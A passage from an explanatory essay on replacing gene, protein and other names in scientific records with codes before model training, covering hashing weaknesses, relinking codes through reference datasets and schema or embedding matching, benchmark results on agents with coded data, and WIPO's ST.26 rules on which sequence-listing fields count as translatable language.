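The fifth step matters because databases refer to one another. NCBI's entry for the yeast gene YAL037W also gives an NCBI number, an SGD number and the gene's position on chromosome I, any one of which is enough to find the name. Zhang and Li deleted all the other columns that described the genes, then recomputed the statistic that determined the right answer to each of their questions. The answers were all the same as before, so the replacement hadn't damaged the evidence.

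Whether to keep the key that links names to codes depends on what the model is for. A biologist who wants to ask about TFC3 needs the key to write the question and read the answer. Destroying the key makes the model hard to use and prevents new records from getting codes that match the old ones. It also protects less than one might expect, because patterns in the data can allow someone to relink codes to names without the key. It is probably better to keep the key on a separate system that the model can't access.

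### Codes that give the name away

Many of the codes that databases already use contain information, so they are not opaque, although reusing them would be easier. The systematic yeast name YAL042W gives the gene's chromosome, arm and strand. Metabolic Engineering Group CBMA's *Saccharomyces Genome Database*, written for students, explains that genes are numbered outwards from the centromere, where the two arms meet. A reader can therefore tell from their names alone that YAL042W and YAL043C are close together.

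Yeast gene names also preserve an old mistake about which chromosome arm is shorter. Geneticists called the shorter arm of each chromosome "left", judging length by how often genes recombined. Sequencing later showed that some left arms are physically longer than the right arms, according to a glossary from the Saccharomyces Genome Database.

SGD's own numbers look more arbitrary. But compare four of them, two of which come from IIIT Delhi's *yeast browse*, a list of yeast genes:

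| SGD number | Systematic name |
| --- | --- |
| S000000001 | YAL001C |
| S000000024 | YAL026C |
| S000000025 | YAL027W |
| S000000035 | YAL037W |

Somebody evidently numbered these genes in chromosome order. A program that assigns codes in the order the names appear would also reveal that order, so it should shuffle the codes first. Even a random public number is no use as a replacement, because anyone can look it up.

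Another shortcut is a *hash*, a fixed calculation that turns any text into a random-looking string of characters. In *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Palayew, Wang and Bader put each gene name through a standard hash called SHA-256 and kept ten characters of the result. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, but anyone with a laptop can hash all 44,476 approved human gene symbols in under a second and list the results next to the names. Ten characters allow about 1.1 trillion values, so the chance that even one pair of symbols shares a hash is below 0.1%, and the list would almost certainly identify every gene.

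This didn't invalidate their experiment, because the text model they tested, Ember-V1, can't run such a calculation, but an AI agent that writes and runs code can. Adding a long secret string to each name before hashing prevents the attack, but someone then has to keep that string secret, and assigning random codes is simpler.

### One code for the dataset, or a new one for each record

If G4071 replaces TFC3 in every record, a model can combine what all the records show about that gene. If the gene gets a different code in each record, the model can use only what that record contains.

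Palayew and colleagues compared the two methods on cells from the human aorta. They wrote each cell as a list of genes, from most to least active, and had Ember-V1 turn the list into a vector. They then assigned each cell the type of the labelled cells whose vectors were most similar. The F1 score in this table runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare cell types as much weight as common ones:

| Labels on the genes | Accuracy | F1 |
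| --- | --- | --- |
| Real names | 90.6% | 0.84 |
| One code per gene | 83.0% | 0.61 |
| A new code each time | 31.1% | 0.08 |

With one code per gene, two muscle cells still share many of the codes near the top of their lists. If the codes change for each cell, no two cells share any, and the low F1 score suggests that the method was mostly guessing common types. The fall from 0.84 to 0.61 is also larger than the accuracy figures imply. The real names seem to have helped most with rare cell types, which had few labelled examples to compare.

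A model that never reads text wouldn't lose even that much. The one in *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026) identifies each gene by its row number in a table of learned vectors. For a gene *g* with measured activity *x*, the model's input is

input = e(g) + W·x + b

where e(g) is the vector in the gene's row, and W and b are learned numbers that are the same for all genes. The spelling of the name appears nowhere. If a developer renumbers the genes, the rows change places and nothing else happens. If the numbers change from record to record, though, each row gets trained on a different gene every time and learns nothing about any of them.

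Replacing a name with a new code in each record works much better when the record also describes the thing named. A protein record includes the sequence, and a reaction record includes the structures, so a model can recognise the same protein or solvent elsewhere without a shared code. The same is true of prose. When Cohen and colleagues gave people and places new codes in every document, the model could still use the surrounding sentences to work out what each person did.

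Within a record, different things still need different codes. Deußer and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on long reasoning puzzles that mention about nine people or places some 67 times. The model scored 0.73 with the real names and 0.70 when each name had its own code. The score fell to 0.52 when all the names shared one marker, presumably because the model could no longer tell the characters apart.

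For gene activity, a developer has to use consistent codes, at least within each study. However, consistent codes preserve the patterns that someone could match against a reference dataset. Changing the codes between studies would make matching harder, but it would also prevent a model from combining what different studies found about the same gene.

### Hidden gene names and reversed evidence

Zhang and Li also used codes to test whether a model's memorized facts about genes keep it from following the data. For their question about endothelial cells, they swapped the values of PECAM1 (the textbook answer) and PAX7 in every cell, so the data now supported PAX7. A program confirmed this by computing each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells.

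They made altered files like this for 18 questions, then repeated the test with codes on ten questions that named genes. Each model answered each question three times. The table gives percentages, first with gene names and then with codes:

| Model | Correct without data | Correct with data | Followed reversed data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90 → 40 | 97 → 100 | 60 → 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 37 | 100 → 90 | 43 → 97 |
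| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73 → 3 | 87 → 83 | 70 → 83 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 87 → 30 | 100 → 93 | 53 → 93 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 87 → 27 | 90 → 83 | 53 → 87 |

The first column of results measures recall, which mostly disappeared. The second measures whether the agents could still find the answer in the data, and they nearly always could. The last shows how often they accepted the data when it contradicted the textbooks, which rose from 58% to 93% for the three Claude models together. So the agents could already analyse the files, but in many runs they apparently relied on what they remembered about the genes instead. Zhang and Li are a little more cautious, because replacing names with codes removes other clues as well as the memory of a particular gene.

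The models recognised the study behind only one question, which was about where the gene TIMP3 is active in the retina. They still answered it correctly 80% of the time when a code replaced the gene's name, because they recalled the study's finding that genes linked to age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, are active in Müller glia cells. On the other nine questions, the Claude models scored 85% without data when given names and 22% when given codes, and the GPT models scored 85% and 20%. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

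Recall can also help an agent catch errors in the data. In one of the 18 questions, Zhang and Li moved the values of RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells, from rods to cones. Claude Sonnet 5 noticed the conflict, suspected a labelling error and answered "rods". That answer still earned full marks on the original benchmark, but Zhang and Li counted it as a failure to follow the data. A biologist who found that pattern in a real file would be right to suspect an error, but an agent that sees only a code instead of the gene's name has no way to notice it. Zhang and Li reply that the agents applied this scepticism selectively, and that most runs that kept the textbook answer never mentioned a conflict.

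The RHO question wasn't among the ten, because its wording was "the rod opsin gene". No list of synonyms is likely to include that phrase, and once the file contained only codes, nobody could have told which code matched it.

Codes also don't prevent guessing by elimination. When Zhang and Li deleted the correct gene from the file, the Claude agents still earned 52% of the credit with codes, compared with 79% with names. One agent wrote that "G21386 is not in the dataset, so C was chosen by elimination".

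### When accuracy falls anyway

Zhang and Li's agents lost little accuracy because they could read the data well, but other models lose far more. In *GenoMorph*, Halder, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested models that name a disease in response to a question in English. Some of the models also received the DNA around a mutation. The researchers replaced each gene and molecule name with one code throughout the training and test questions, so that BRCA1 might always be gene_1, and left the DNA unchanged. GenoMorph builds on BioReason, an earlier system that combines a DNA model with a language model.

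| Model | Reads DNA | Accuracy with names | Accuracy with codes | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | no | 88.97% | 49.31% | 39.66 |
| BioReason, trained on examples | yes | 90.69% | 60.34% | 30.35 |
| BioReason, with reinforcement learning | yes | 82.75% | 51.72% | 31.03 |
| GenoMorph, first stage of training | yes | 93.10% | 55.86% | 37.24 |
| GenoMorph, with reinforcement learning | yes | 95.52% | 92.07% | 3.45 |
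| GenoMorph, final version | yes | 97.59% | 94.83% | 2.76 |

Access to the DNA was not enough. After its first stage of training, GenoMorph lost almost as much accuracy as the model given only text. In the next stage, it learned to do part of its reasoning in internal vectors instead of written words, which raised its accuracy with codes from 55.86% to 90.34%. The DNA was the same in both stages, so the earlier version had not used information that was available to it.

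Halder and colleagues used the same codes in training and testing, so a model could memorise that gene_1 goes with breast cancer, as it might have done with BRCA1. Qwen3, which they list among the trained models, got nearly half the answers right with neither names nor DNA, while GPT-4o, without training on these questions, got 12.8%. GenoMorph could also recognise a gene from its DNA and recall the disease from training. The results therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that GenoMorph reasons from the DNA and the biological pathways involved. A better test would use new codes in the test questions and only genes that were absent from training.

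Sometimes replacing names makes a question impossible to answer. Deußer and colleagues' software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" in a multiple-choice question about solar eclipses, so the model had to decide whether the Moon blocks one unnamed place from another. A wrong answer to that question isn't evidence that the model lacks knowledge of astronomy. On a test of answering questions from supplied documents, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32, and it's hard to tell how much of the fall came from questions that had become impossible to answer. Telling the model that its input contained codes made no real difference.

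Zhang and Li's check with a reference statistic separates these cases. If a simple program can still get the answer from the coded files, the information is there and any loss comes from the model. If it can't, the replacement has removed scientific information needed to answer the question. A developer should run such a check on a sample of questions before attributing a loss to the model or the codes.

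### Models that learned from codes

All the models above learned from text with real names and met the codes later. Cohen and colleagues' "knowledgeless" models had codes in place of most names from the beginning. The comparison here is between two versions of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, one trained on ordinary text and one on the same text with codes. The scores are averages over several tests:

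| Task | Trained with names | Trained with codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions without a source text | 34.1 | 2.9 |
| Factual questions with a source text | 43.1 | 48.1 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 55.6 | 60.8 |

The model trained with codes lost nearly all its factual recall and got better at using the information it was given. Nobody could answer a question about PERSON184 without a source text, but Cohen and colleagues also report a score of 2.9 on the version of the test that kept the real names, so the model hadn't learned the facts.

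This suggests that codes don't prevent a model from reasoning about documents, and that GPT-4o mini scored poorly more because of how the software replaced the names, or because the model wasn't used to codes. The two studies used different tests, so the comparison is loose. Cohen and colleagues also tried swapping each name for a random real name of the same kind. On questions that required looking up a source, this raised the score from 35.7 to 38.1, while codes raised it to 44.9.

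The share of names replaced mattered a great deal. When only half of the names that the software found were replaced, the model still scored 20.9 on factual questions without a source, compared with 9.0 when three quarters were replaced. In scientific records, forgetting a list of gene synonyms could have a similar effect, since the model would learn about a gene under whichever name the program missed.

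Cohen and colleagues also continued training the model that had already read the names, this time on text with codes. Its score on factual questions without a source fell only from 34.1 to 28.5. Later training on coded records leaves most of this knowledge in place, so a developer who wants a model without it has to replace the names before training starts.

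## Recovering names from relations in the data

Replacing a gene's name with a random code such as G4071 hides the name but preserves the gene's relations to other genes. If the gene is active in the same cells as a dozen others, its code appears alongside their codes. Someone who has a *reference dataset*, a second dataset that still includes the names, can look there for a gene with matching relations and so recover the name.

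### Matching columns without reading them

Database engineers often have to merge two tables whose column names and values they can't interpret. In *On Schema Matching with Opaque Column Names and Data Values*, Kang and Naughton (2003) proposed a method that ignores the wording of both the names and the values. Their program measures how much each column reveals about every other column in the same table. It then looks for the pairing of columns between the two tables that makes these measurements agree best.

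The measure is mutual information. For columns X and Y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) p(y))]

where p(x, y) is the share of rows that contain both value x and value y, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if the columns are unrelated. A column's mutual information with itself is its *entropy*, which is higher when the column has many values that are equally common. As in the example of sex and diagnosis, recoding the values changes neither number.

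The measurements form a weighted graph for each table. Every column is a point labelled with its entropy, and every pair of columns is joined by a line labelled with their mutual information.

Here are two small invented tables. The first three columns describe eight samples with names, and the last three describe eight different samples with codes, so the rows don't correspond.

| Organism | Kingdom | Storage | C1 | C2 | C3 |
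| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mouse | animal | fresh | b | r | v |
| mouse | animal | frozen | a | p | u |
| frog | animal | fresh | a | s | v |
| frog | animal | frozen | b | q | u |
| yeast | fungus | fresh | a | r | v |
| yeast | fungus | frozen | b | p | u |
| mould | fungus | fresh | a | s | v |
| mould | fungus | frozen | a | q | u |

The two graphs have these weights, in bits:

| Named table | Weight | Coded table | Weight |
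| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organism | 2.00 | C2 | 2.00 |
| Kingdom | 1.00 | C3 | 1.00 |
| Storage | 1.00 | C1 | 0.95 |
| Organism and kingdom | 1.00 | C2 and C3 | 1.00 |
| Organism and storage | 0.00 | C2 and C1 | 0.20 |
| Kingdom and storage | 0.00 | C3 and C1 | 0.05 |

Entropy is enough to show that C2 is the organism, but it can't separate the other two columns, because kingdom and storage both have an entropy of exactly 1 bit in the named table. Mutual information can separate them. The organism determines the kingdom but doesn't help predict storage. Likewise, C2 determines C3 but barely helps predict C1, so C3 is the kingdom and C1 is storage.

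A simple way to score a pairing is to square the difference between each pair of weights and add up the results. The correct pairing scores 0.05, and the next best of the six possible pairings scores 1.64. Tables with 20 columns have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, so a program can't try them all. Of the search methods Kang and Naughton tried, hill climbing worked best. It starts with a pairing and keeps making small changes that improve the score.

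### How often it works

Hellenberg, Mahling and colleagues tested this method in *PRISMA* (2025) on tables in which they had hashed every column name and value. They added a different ending to the text in each table before hashing it, so the same word had a different hash in each. They compared the method with two others. One, from *Uninterpreted schema matching with embedded value mapping under opaque column names* (2010), compares how often the most common value occurs in each column, then the second most common, and so on. The other, their own, also looks for columns that determine another column, as the class may determine the teacher in a school timetable.

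The scores are F1, which for most of the single tables is just the share of columns matched correctly:

| Data | Columns | Kang and Naughton | Value frequencies | Hellenberg and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musicians | 20 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Customers | 22 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Seven mixed datasets | 4–9 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Molecules | 23 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Film rentals, in 12 or 13 linked tables | 2–18 per table | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

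Even the 0.23 for the molecule tables is well above chance, since random guessing would match about one column in 20 in the larger single tables. But about three quarters of the columns in the molecule tables were matched wrongly, which might reassure a developer who wants to hide names in chemical data.

The result from Hellenberg and colleagues shouldn't be very reassuring, because they hashed the measurements too. A stripped scientific record keeps its measurements, which are the reason to have it. On the unhashed molecule tables, a program that compares values and ignores column names scored 0.84. Some of those values were text, so the score could be lower for purely numerical data.

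Matching columns by their data doesn't require special software. *Artifact Distillation* (2026) includes written advice for language models on joining tables with hashed column names, which is to ignore the names and compare data types, ranges and sets of values. An agent that can open both tables could follow this advice.

The method assumes that relations between columns are similar in both datasets. Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning to Jointly Schema Match, Impute, and Transform Databases*, explain why this is reasonable for hospital records. The share of men may differ between two hospitals, but the relation between sex and height probably doesn't. Diabetes, excess weight and high blood pressure also tend to occur together everywhere. Looking at one column at a time works badly here because many columns contain only yes or no values, so two equally common diseases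 look the same. Once a few columns were matched, Tripathi and colleagues could identify most of the other columns the databases shared.

### From columns to single values

In a table of gene activity with one row per cell, each gene is a column, so column matching could relink genes to their names directly. In most other records, names are values within a column. Kang, Han and colleagues extended column matching to such values in *Establishing Value Mappings Using Statistical Models and User Feedback*.

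Their program gives every value a *signature*, a list of numbers that describes how it occurs. In the simplest version, the list starts with the value's frequency. In one of their examples, a table lists four university employees, three of whom are married, so the signature of "Married" is [0.75]. Suppose somebody works out that the code D7 in another table means "Ph.D.". Two of the four employees are married and have a Ph.D., so the signature of "Married" becomes [0.75, 0.5]. Each new match adds a number to the other signatures and makes them easier to tell apart.

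The program proposes the ten most likely matches, a person accepts or rejects them, and the program tries again. Kang and colleagues tested it on US census records with 17 columns, using 5,000 people from New York and 5,000 from California. There were 222 values to match. With the best type of signature, 82% of the proposals were correct.

The results depended heavily on how similar the two groups were. Comparing people in their thirties with people in their forties gave 84% correct proposals, but comparing teenagers with army veterans gave only 30%. Few teenagers own a house or are married, so the same value has different neighbours in the two tables. Data from a lab that studies only tumours might be similarly hard to match against a reference dataset from healthy tissue.

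Another test is more worrying for a developer because it shows that a single readable field can help to relink codes in other fields. When the program had only two columns of occupation codes, 32% of its proposals were correct. Adding one column whose values it already knew raised this to 89%. If a developer recodes protein names but leaves the taxonomy numbers in place, those numbers could serve as the known column.

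The census experiments also had a person who knew which proposals were right, which someone relinking codes may not have. When Kang and colleagues made 10% of the feedback wrong, accepting some wrong proposals and rejecting some right ones, the program still found 216 of the 222 matches, along with seven false ones.

### Matching whole networks of facts

Many scientific databases can be written as a *knowledge graph*, a collection of facts that each link two things by a relation, such as "this gene encodes this protein". Matching two knowledge graphs means finding the things that appear in both.

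Peng, Bonald and Suchanek (2025), in *FLORA*, do this by spreading matches through relations that usually have only one answer. They call this property *functionality* and define it as

fun(r) = (number of things with at least one r fact) ÷ (number of r facts)

The relation "has capital" scores close to 1 because nearly every country has one capital. If France is matched in both graphs, then the capitals listed for it match too. South Africa has three capitals, so the program also calculates a local score for each thing, which is 1/3 for South Africa. A match is only as strong as the weakest evidence it depends on. Relations can also be combined, since a surname or a birth date alone doesn't identify a person, but the two together usually do.

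The same steps would relink a gene to its name. Suppose a coded record gives the sequence of the protein that G4071 encodes, and the reference dataset lists the same sequence for the protein encoded by TFC3. The program can match the two proteins by their sequence. If only one gene in each dataset encodes that protein, G4071 must be TFC3. The program can then use this match to identify whatever is linked to G4071.

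Peng and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ones on the main benchmarks without learning from any matched examples. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Entity Alignment Based on Personalized Discriminative Rooted Tree*, also found that a method without matched examples could beat many that had them.

Programs that work without examples may still use names, though. *SE-GNN* (2025) reports excellent results with no matched pairs, but its program makes its own first pairs by using a language model to compare the meanings of entities and their neighbours. Peng and colleagues' program begins by comparing *literals*, which are values such as dates, numbers and strings of text. Removing names takes away many of these starting points, so the benchmark results probably overstate how well the programs would work on coded records. The sequences, structures and measurements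 remain, and these are also literals.

### Matching two models' internal vectors

A similar method might work even on a trained model. Two models usually give the same item quite different embeddings (lists of numbers), but the relations between items can still be alike, with similar items close together in both.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate one text model's embeddings into another's without any text that both have processed. For one pair of models, the translated embedding was closest to the correct one in a batch of 8,192 texts 99% of the time. Two simpler methods scored 0%. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) does this with simpler, linear calculations. It also describes how an attacker with leaked embeddings from an unknown model could translate them into a familiar model's embeddings, then use existing methods to turn them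 back into text.

A model trained on coded gene activity has a vector for each code, and a model trained on named data has a vector for each gene. Aligning the two sets of vectors might reveal which gene each code stands for, even if the developer released the first model without its data. This is a guess, because the vec2vec result comes from two models trained on human text, and its training and test texts were of the same kind. Gene vectors may also be harder to align because there are only thousands of genes.

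### A sequence is its own key

Biological sequences make most of this work unnecessary, because a protein's sequence is both the data that a model needs and a label that anyone can look up. The sequence in INSDC's record for the white clover protein begins MDFIVAIFALF, and those 11 letters are probably enough to find it. There are 20¹¹, or about 200 trillion, possible strings of that length. UniProt holds more than 200 million sequences, or roughly 70 billion positions if the average length is 350. If amino acids occurred at random, the chance of an accidental match anywhere in UniProt would be about one in 3,000. Real proteins share segments with their relatives, so a search may return those too, but their names are usually also informative.

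The search also takes little computation. *Rethinking Text-based Protein Understanding* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program MMseqs2 can make 100 million comparisons in under a minute on one processor. Only removing or changing the sequence would prevent this kind of relinking, and that would defeat the purpose of the dataset.

Software can name proteins that nobody has named. EMBL-EBI's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation* reports that more than 50 million UniProt entries were labelled only as uncharacterized proteins. Google Research then built ProtNLM, a model that predicts a protein's name from its amino acid sequence, and UniProt added over 40 million of its predictions.

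Like a translation program, ProtNLM converts amino acid sequences into protein names. UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), an interview with Andreea Gane of Google, explains that the developers trained it on UniProt's pairs of sequences and names after removing or cleaning up poor names. Later versions also used the name of the organism, which helped with names that only make sense for some kinds of life, such as "capsid protein", since capsid proteins normally come from viruses.

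The accuracy of the names is hard to judge. A protein can have several correct names, so a prediction that differs from the database may still be right. If little is known about the protein, an expert may have no way to check the prediction. A curator who evaluated the predictions at EMBL-EBI called them "overall remarkably good", but Gane warned that such models can produce plausible but wrong names.

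### What the leaky benchmarks measured

Other models write whole descriptions of what a protein does. Wu and colleagues found that many of the benchmarks used to test these models leak, meaning that the test proteins are too similar to the training proteins. When they copied each test protein's label from the most similar training protein, the label was right more than half the time for most tasks, and in some cases over 95% of the time.

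They then compared copying with language models trained for the task. These scores measure how closely the wording agrees with the database, out of 100:

| Benchmark | Best language model tested | Copying from the most similar protein |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mol-Instructions, average of four tasks | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| UniProtQA | 62.2 | 91.4 |
| Swiss-Prot descriptions | 62.1 | 80.6 |
| ProteinKG25 | 71.4 | 76.2 |

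Wu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly memorised features of the training data and learned little biology. This is a serious criticism of the models as tools for discovery, but it doesn't make names any safer to hide, because an attacker can relink a protein's code to its name without understanding the protein. The similarity that causes the leak in the benchmarks also lets an attacker copy a name from a related protein.

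Copying the nearest protein's label can also fail when the labels come from different tasks. When Wu and colleagues pooled the labels for all four Mol-Instructions tasks, the score for describing proteins fell from 76.0 to 25.4. The nearest protein in a mixed pool may have a label that answers a different question, such as where its active segment is.

Proteins without close relatives are a better test of prediction. In *Prot2Text-V2*, Fei, Chatziannastasis and colleagues (2025) tested several systems on proteins with little similarity to the training set. An earlier system, Prot2Text, reproduced the database's description exactly for 32% of them. Their own system did better on various measures.

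How the model was built matters more here than its score. It joins ESM2, trained on protein sequences, to Llama 3.1, trained on text, through a small two-layer network. The first stage of training adjusted this network so that each protein's vector moved towards the vector for its own description and away from those of other proteins. Llama was then trained to write descriptions from the protein vectors. The training set had about 250,000 proteins.

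So a model that has learned from sequences can be connected to English later, with far less data than it took to train either the sequence model or the language model. A developer who trains on stripped records can't rely on the stripping to prevent this, because anyone with the model's weights and a copy of Swiss-Prot could try it.

### What stays hidden

These results may seem to suggest that coding achieves nothing. It does remove the spellings, and there is a precise sense in which they don't come back. If a program draws codes at random, without regard to the names, then

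P(names | coded data) = P(names | pattern)

The *pattern* is everything that stays the same when the codes are swapped with one another, including all the measurements, sequences and relations. The codes themselves add no information about the names unless the codes or the rows follow the names' alphabetical order.

A reader who knows how people choose names can still infer a little about spelling from the pattern. Three genes with similar sequences probably have similar symbols, as KLF1, KLF2 and KLF3 do. But nobody could work out the letters K, L and F from the sequences alone. A model trained only on coded records can't link them back to names until someone gives it a list of names.

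A reference dataset is enough to recover the names, except where the pattern has a *symmetry*, a way of exchanging names that leaves every relation unchanged. The invented tables above have several. Once the columns are matched, there are 4! × 2 × 2 = 96 ways to assign the four organisms, two kingdoms and two types of storage to the codes. Comparing the two tables rules out 80 of them. The other 16 fit equally well, because the relations in the named table stay the same if we exchange mouse with frog, yeast with mould, fresh with frozen, or the animals as a group with the fungi. A column for genome size would identify the organisms and their kingdoms, but might leave fresh and frozen ambiguous.

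In the employee table in Kang and colleagues' paper, both men are professors with a Ph.D. and neither woman is, so the values "M", "Professor" and "Ph.D." always appear together and have identical frequencies and neighbours. If someone replaced these values with codes and hid the column names, nobody could tell from the frequencies and neighbours which code meant which.

Real datasets have fewer exact symmetries because they are larger and contain measurements. *Matching of Markov Databases Under Random Column Repetitions* (2022) proves that in certain random databases, the counts of values in each column become unique as the database grows. Scientific data aren't random in this way, and some ties remain however large the dataset is. The human genes HBA1 and HBA2 encode identical proteins, for example, so protein sequences alone can't distinguish their codes. Near-ties are probably more common.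 Two genes active in almost the same cells may be easy to confuse if the reference dataset comes from another laboratory.

Relinking names to codes in a large dataset takes little information. There are 19,000! ways to assign 19,000 gene names to 19,000 codes, so picking the right one takes log₂(19,000!), or about 243,000 bits (30 kilobytes). The genes form 180 million pairs, so if the evidence from different pairs simply added up, each pair would have to contribute only 0.0013 bits. Evidence from overlapping pairs doesn't simply add up, but the amount needed from each pair is small enough to leave a wide margin.

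Coding therefore protects reasonably well against a model learning words during training, but poorly against a person or agent who has a named database and wants to use it.

### Which genes people studied

Even if nobody links the codes back to names, the pattern of relations in the data still reflects what researchers chose to study. They study some genes more than others, so in a database built from many separate studies, a popular gene has more records, measurements and links to diseases than an obscure one. Replacing the popular gene's name with G4071 doesn't change any of this.

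In UniProt, for example, about a quarter of the entries had no informative name before ProtNLM. A program that treats placeholder names as missing values would have preserved those gaps. The 40 million predicted names have since filled many of them, so the name field is a weaker sign of research attention in newer copies of the database than in older ones.

Other fields better preserve signs that people have studied a protein. A high evidence rating in UniProt's PE line, which a first pass at removing natural language would keep, partly reflects that somebody did an experiment. An entry's membership in Swiss-Prot is a similar clue.

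A ranking of 19,000 genes by how much attention they have received can hold at most 30 kilobytes of information, the same limit as for the list that links genes to codes, because each is an ordering of 19,000 items. The ranking would also reveal little about people. It might show that they cared more about genes involved in cancer than about genes for the sense of smell, but only to a reader who could identify those genes. It wouldn't explain how a reviewer judges an argument or what a user wants to hear.

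The trace of research attention is a bigger problem for the science. Suppose a database links G4071 to 40 diseases and G4072 to two. G4071 may have more effects on the body, or researchers may just have studied it more. A model trained on stripped records has no papers showing which experiments people tried, so it could easily mistake the amount of research on a gene for a property of the gene.

Developers can reduce this by using data from experiments that measure every gene at once, so popular genes get no more measurements than obscure ones. They can also limit the number of records per gene, though a limit of 100 would discard 98% of the data on a gene with 5,000 records. Neither method completely removes the influence of people's choices, since someone still decided which tissues to sample and which species to sequence.

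## Can a rule separate data from language

So far, a person has had to decide field by field what to delete, recode or keep. A rule that a program could apply would take less work, and outsiders could check that the developer had followed it.

Here are six candidate rules, applied to the same ten fields. They are scored against an answer key in which a value counts as language if it consists of words, names or abbreviations that somebody chose. By that definition, the first seven fields are language and the last three are data, ignoring the "m" after the altitude. L stands for language, D for data, a question mark for a guess, and a dash for no verdict.

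| Field | Example | Declared type | Closed list | Translation | Recoding | Word statistics | Embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note | non-cyanogenic | L | L | L | D | L | L |
| Product | beta-glucosidase | L | L | L | L | L? | L |
| Gene | AXL2 | L | D | D | L | L | L |
| Organism | Trifolium repens | L | D | D | L | L? | L? |
| Strain | Sprague-Dawley | L | L | L | L | L? | L? |
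| Sex | female | L | D | L | L | – | L |
| Unit | microlitre | D | D | L | D | L? | L |
| EC number | 3.2.1.21 | L | D | D | D | L? | D? |
| Altitude | 330.12 m | L | L | D | D | – | D? |
| Sequence | MDFIVAIFALF … | D | L | D | D | D | D? |
| Correct | | 7 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

The embedding rule's perfect score depends on five guesses, and the rule is much less reliable for single values than the table suggests.

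### Declared types and closed lists

The simplest rule is to call a value language if the schema declares it as text. INSDC declares altitudes and EC numbers as "text" along with notes, so the rule counts them all as language, even though INSDC designed its qualifiers partly so that submitters could avoid free-text descriptions. It misses units in the Open Reaction Database, because submitters choose them from a list.

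The closed-list rule counts a value as data if it appears on a fixed list. It does worst, because no list contains every altitude or protein. A developer could exempt numbers and sequences, but then the exemption would decide most cases instead of the list.

The rule is ambiguous because its result depends on whether it is applied to letters, words or whole values. If it is applied to letters, a protein sequence comes from a closed list, since each letter is one of 20, but so does an English sentence, which is also written with a small set of characters.

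The name AXL2 is on the list of yeast genes because a biologist coined it and a database accepted it. Its place on the list shows that somebody approved the wording, but does not remove it. A closed list is still useful because it limits a submitter choosing from *k* options to log₂ *k* bits.

### What a patent translator has to translate

The translation rule counts a value as language if it would need translating for a reader of another language. Patent offices already use this rule. Applicants who disclose a DNA or protein sequence have to file it in a standard format, and because the offices work in many languages, they need to know which parts of the file to translate. *Standard ST.26*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, specifies those parts. Offices around the world switched to it on 1 July 2022, and the US patent office (USPTO) wrote it into its own rules,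 as its *Content of a "Sequence Listing XML"* (2024) explains.

WIPO's *Standard ST.26* (version 1.6, 2023) defines *free text* as a value in the form of a descriptive phrase or some other specified format, and *language-dependent free text* as free text that may require translation. The wording of both definitions is the same in the newest version.

WIPO's standard has 81 qualifiers for DNA and RNA sequences, 49 of which take free text. Table 5 of the standard's first annex lists 34 of those 49 as language-dependent. The other 15 include the EC number, the latitude and longitude, and the sequence of a repeated stretch of DNA. INSDC gives these the same "text" format as prose, so WIPO's list corrects much of what the declared-type rule gets wrong.

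Some of the distinctions are hard to explain:

| On the list | Example | Not on the list | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gene_synonym | Hox-3.3 | gene | ilvE |
| strain | BALB/c | cell_line | MCF7 |
| haplogroup | H* | haplotype | Dw3 B5 Cw1 A1 |
| standard_name | dotted | operon | lac |
| frequency | 1 in 12 | rpt_unit_seq | aagggc |

Under the first row, a gene symbol can be classed as language once it goes out of date. When the human gene committee replaced SEPT1 with SEPTIN1, the old symbol became a synonym, so it now belongs in a field that may require translation, although nobody would translate either symbol. WIPO doesn't explain why it put synonyms on the list, but it may be because old gene names are sometimes whole phrases.

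Each listed qualifier has a slot for English and a slot for one other language, and applicants can fill in either or both. In one of WIPO's examples, the English slot contains "cleaves carbohydrate chain" and the other contains the same phrase in French. Qualifiers that aren't on the list have only the first slot. A code at the top of the file identifies the second language. This is about as clear a marker as a stripping program could need, but it exists only in patent filings.

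The organism field is on the list, but WIPO exempts Latin names of genus and species. An applicant with a tomato gene enters *Solanum lycopersicum* as the organism and may put "common name: tomato" in a note. A name like "Canine adenovirus type 2" is not exempt. Phrases such as "in vitro" count as English because scientists use them internationally.

These exemptions make sense for translators, but they create a problem for a developer who wants to keep language out. French and Japanese biologists both write AXL2 and *Trifolium repens*, so the names that need no translation link a record to the literature in every language.

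WIPO also limits free text to 1,000 characters, except in the field for a protein's sequence, and asks applicants to use only a few short terms. If each character can be any of 95, a value of that length can hold up to 6,570 bits, or about 820 bytes, which is enough for a long paragraph.

Version 1.7 has been in force since July 2024, and WIPO lists version 2.0 as taking effect on 1 July 2027. The European Patent Office's *Sequence Listings Task Force* (2025) describes the two main changes. Applicants will be able to include very short sequences, and they will have to write certain modified building blocks with the symbol for the unmodified form. Neither change affects what needs translation. The task force also found no general support for proposing another revision in November 2026.

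### Replacing values with random codes

Under the recoding rule, a value counts as data if some scientific use of the data would suffer when every distinct value in the field was replaced with its own random code. Otherwise the value was only a label and counts as language.

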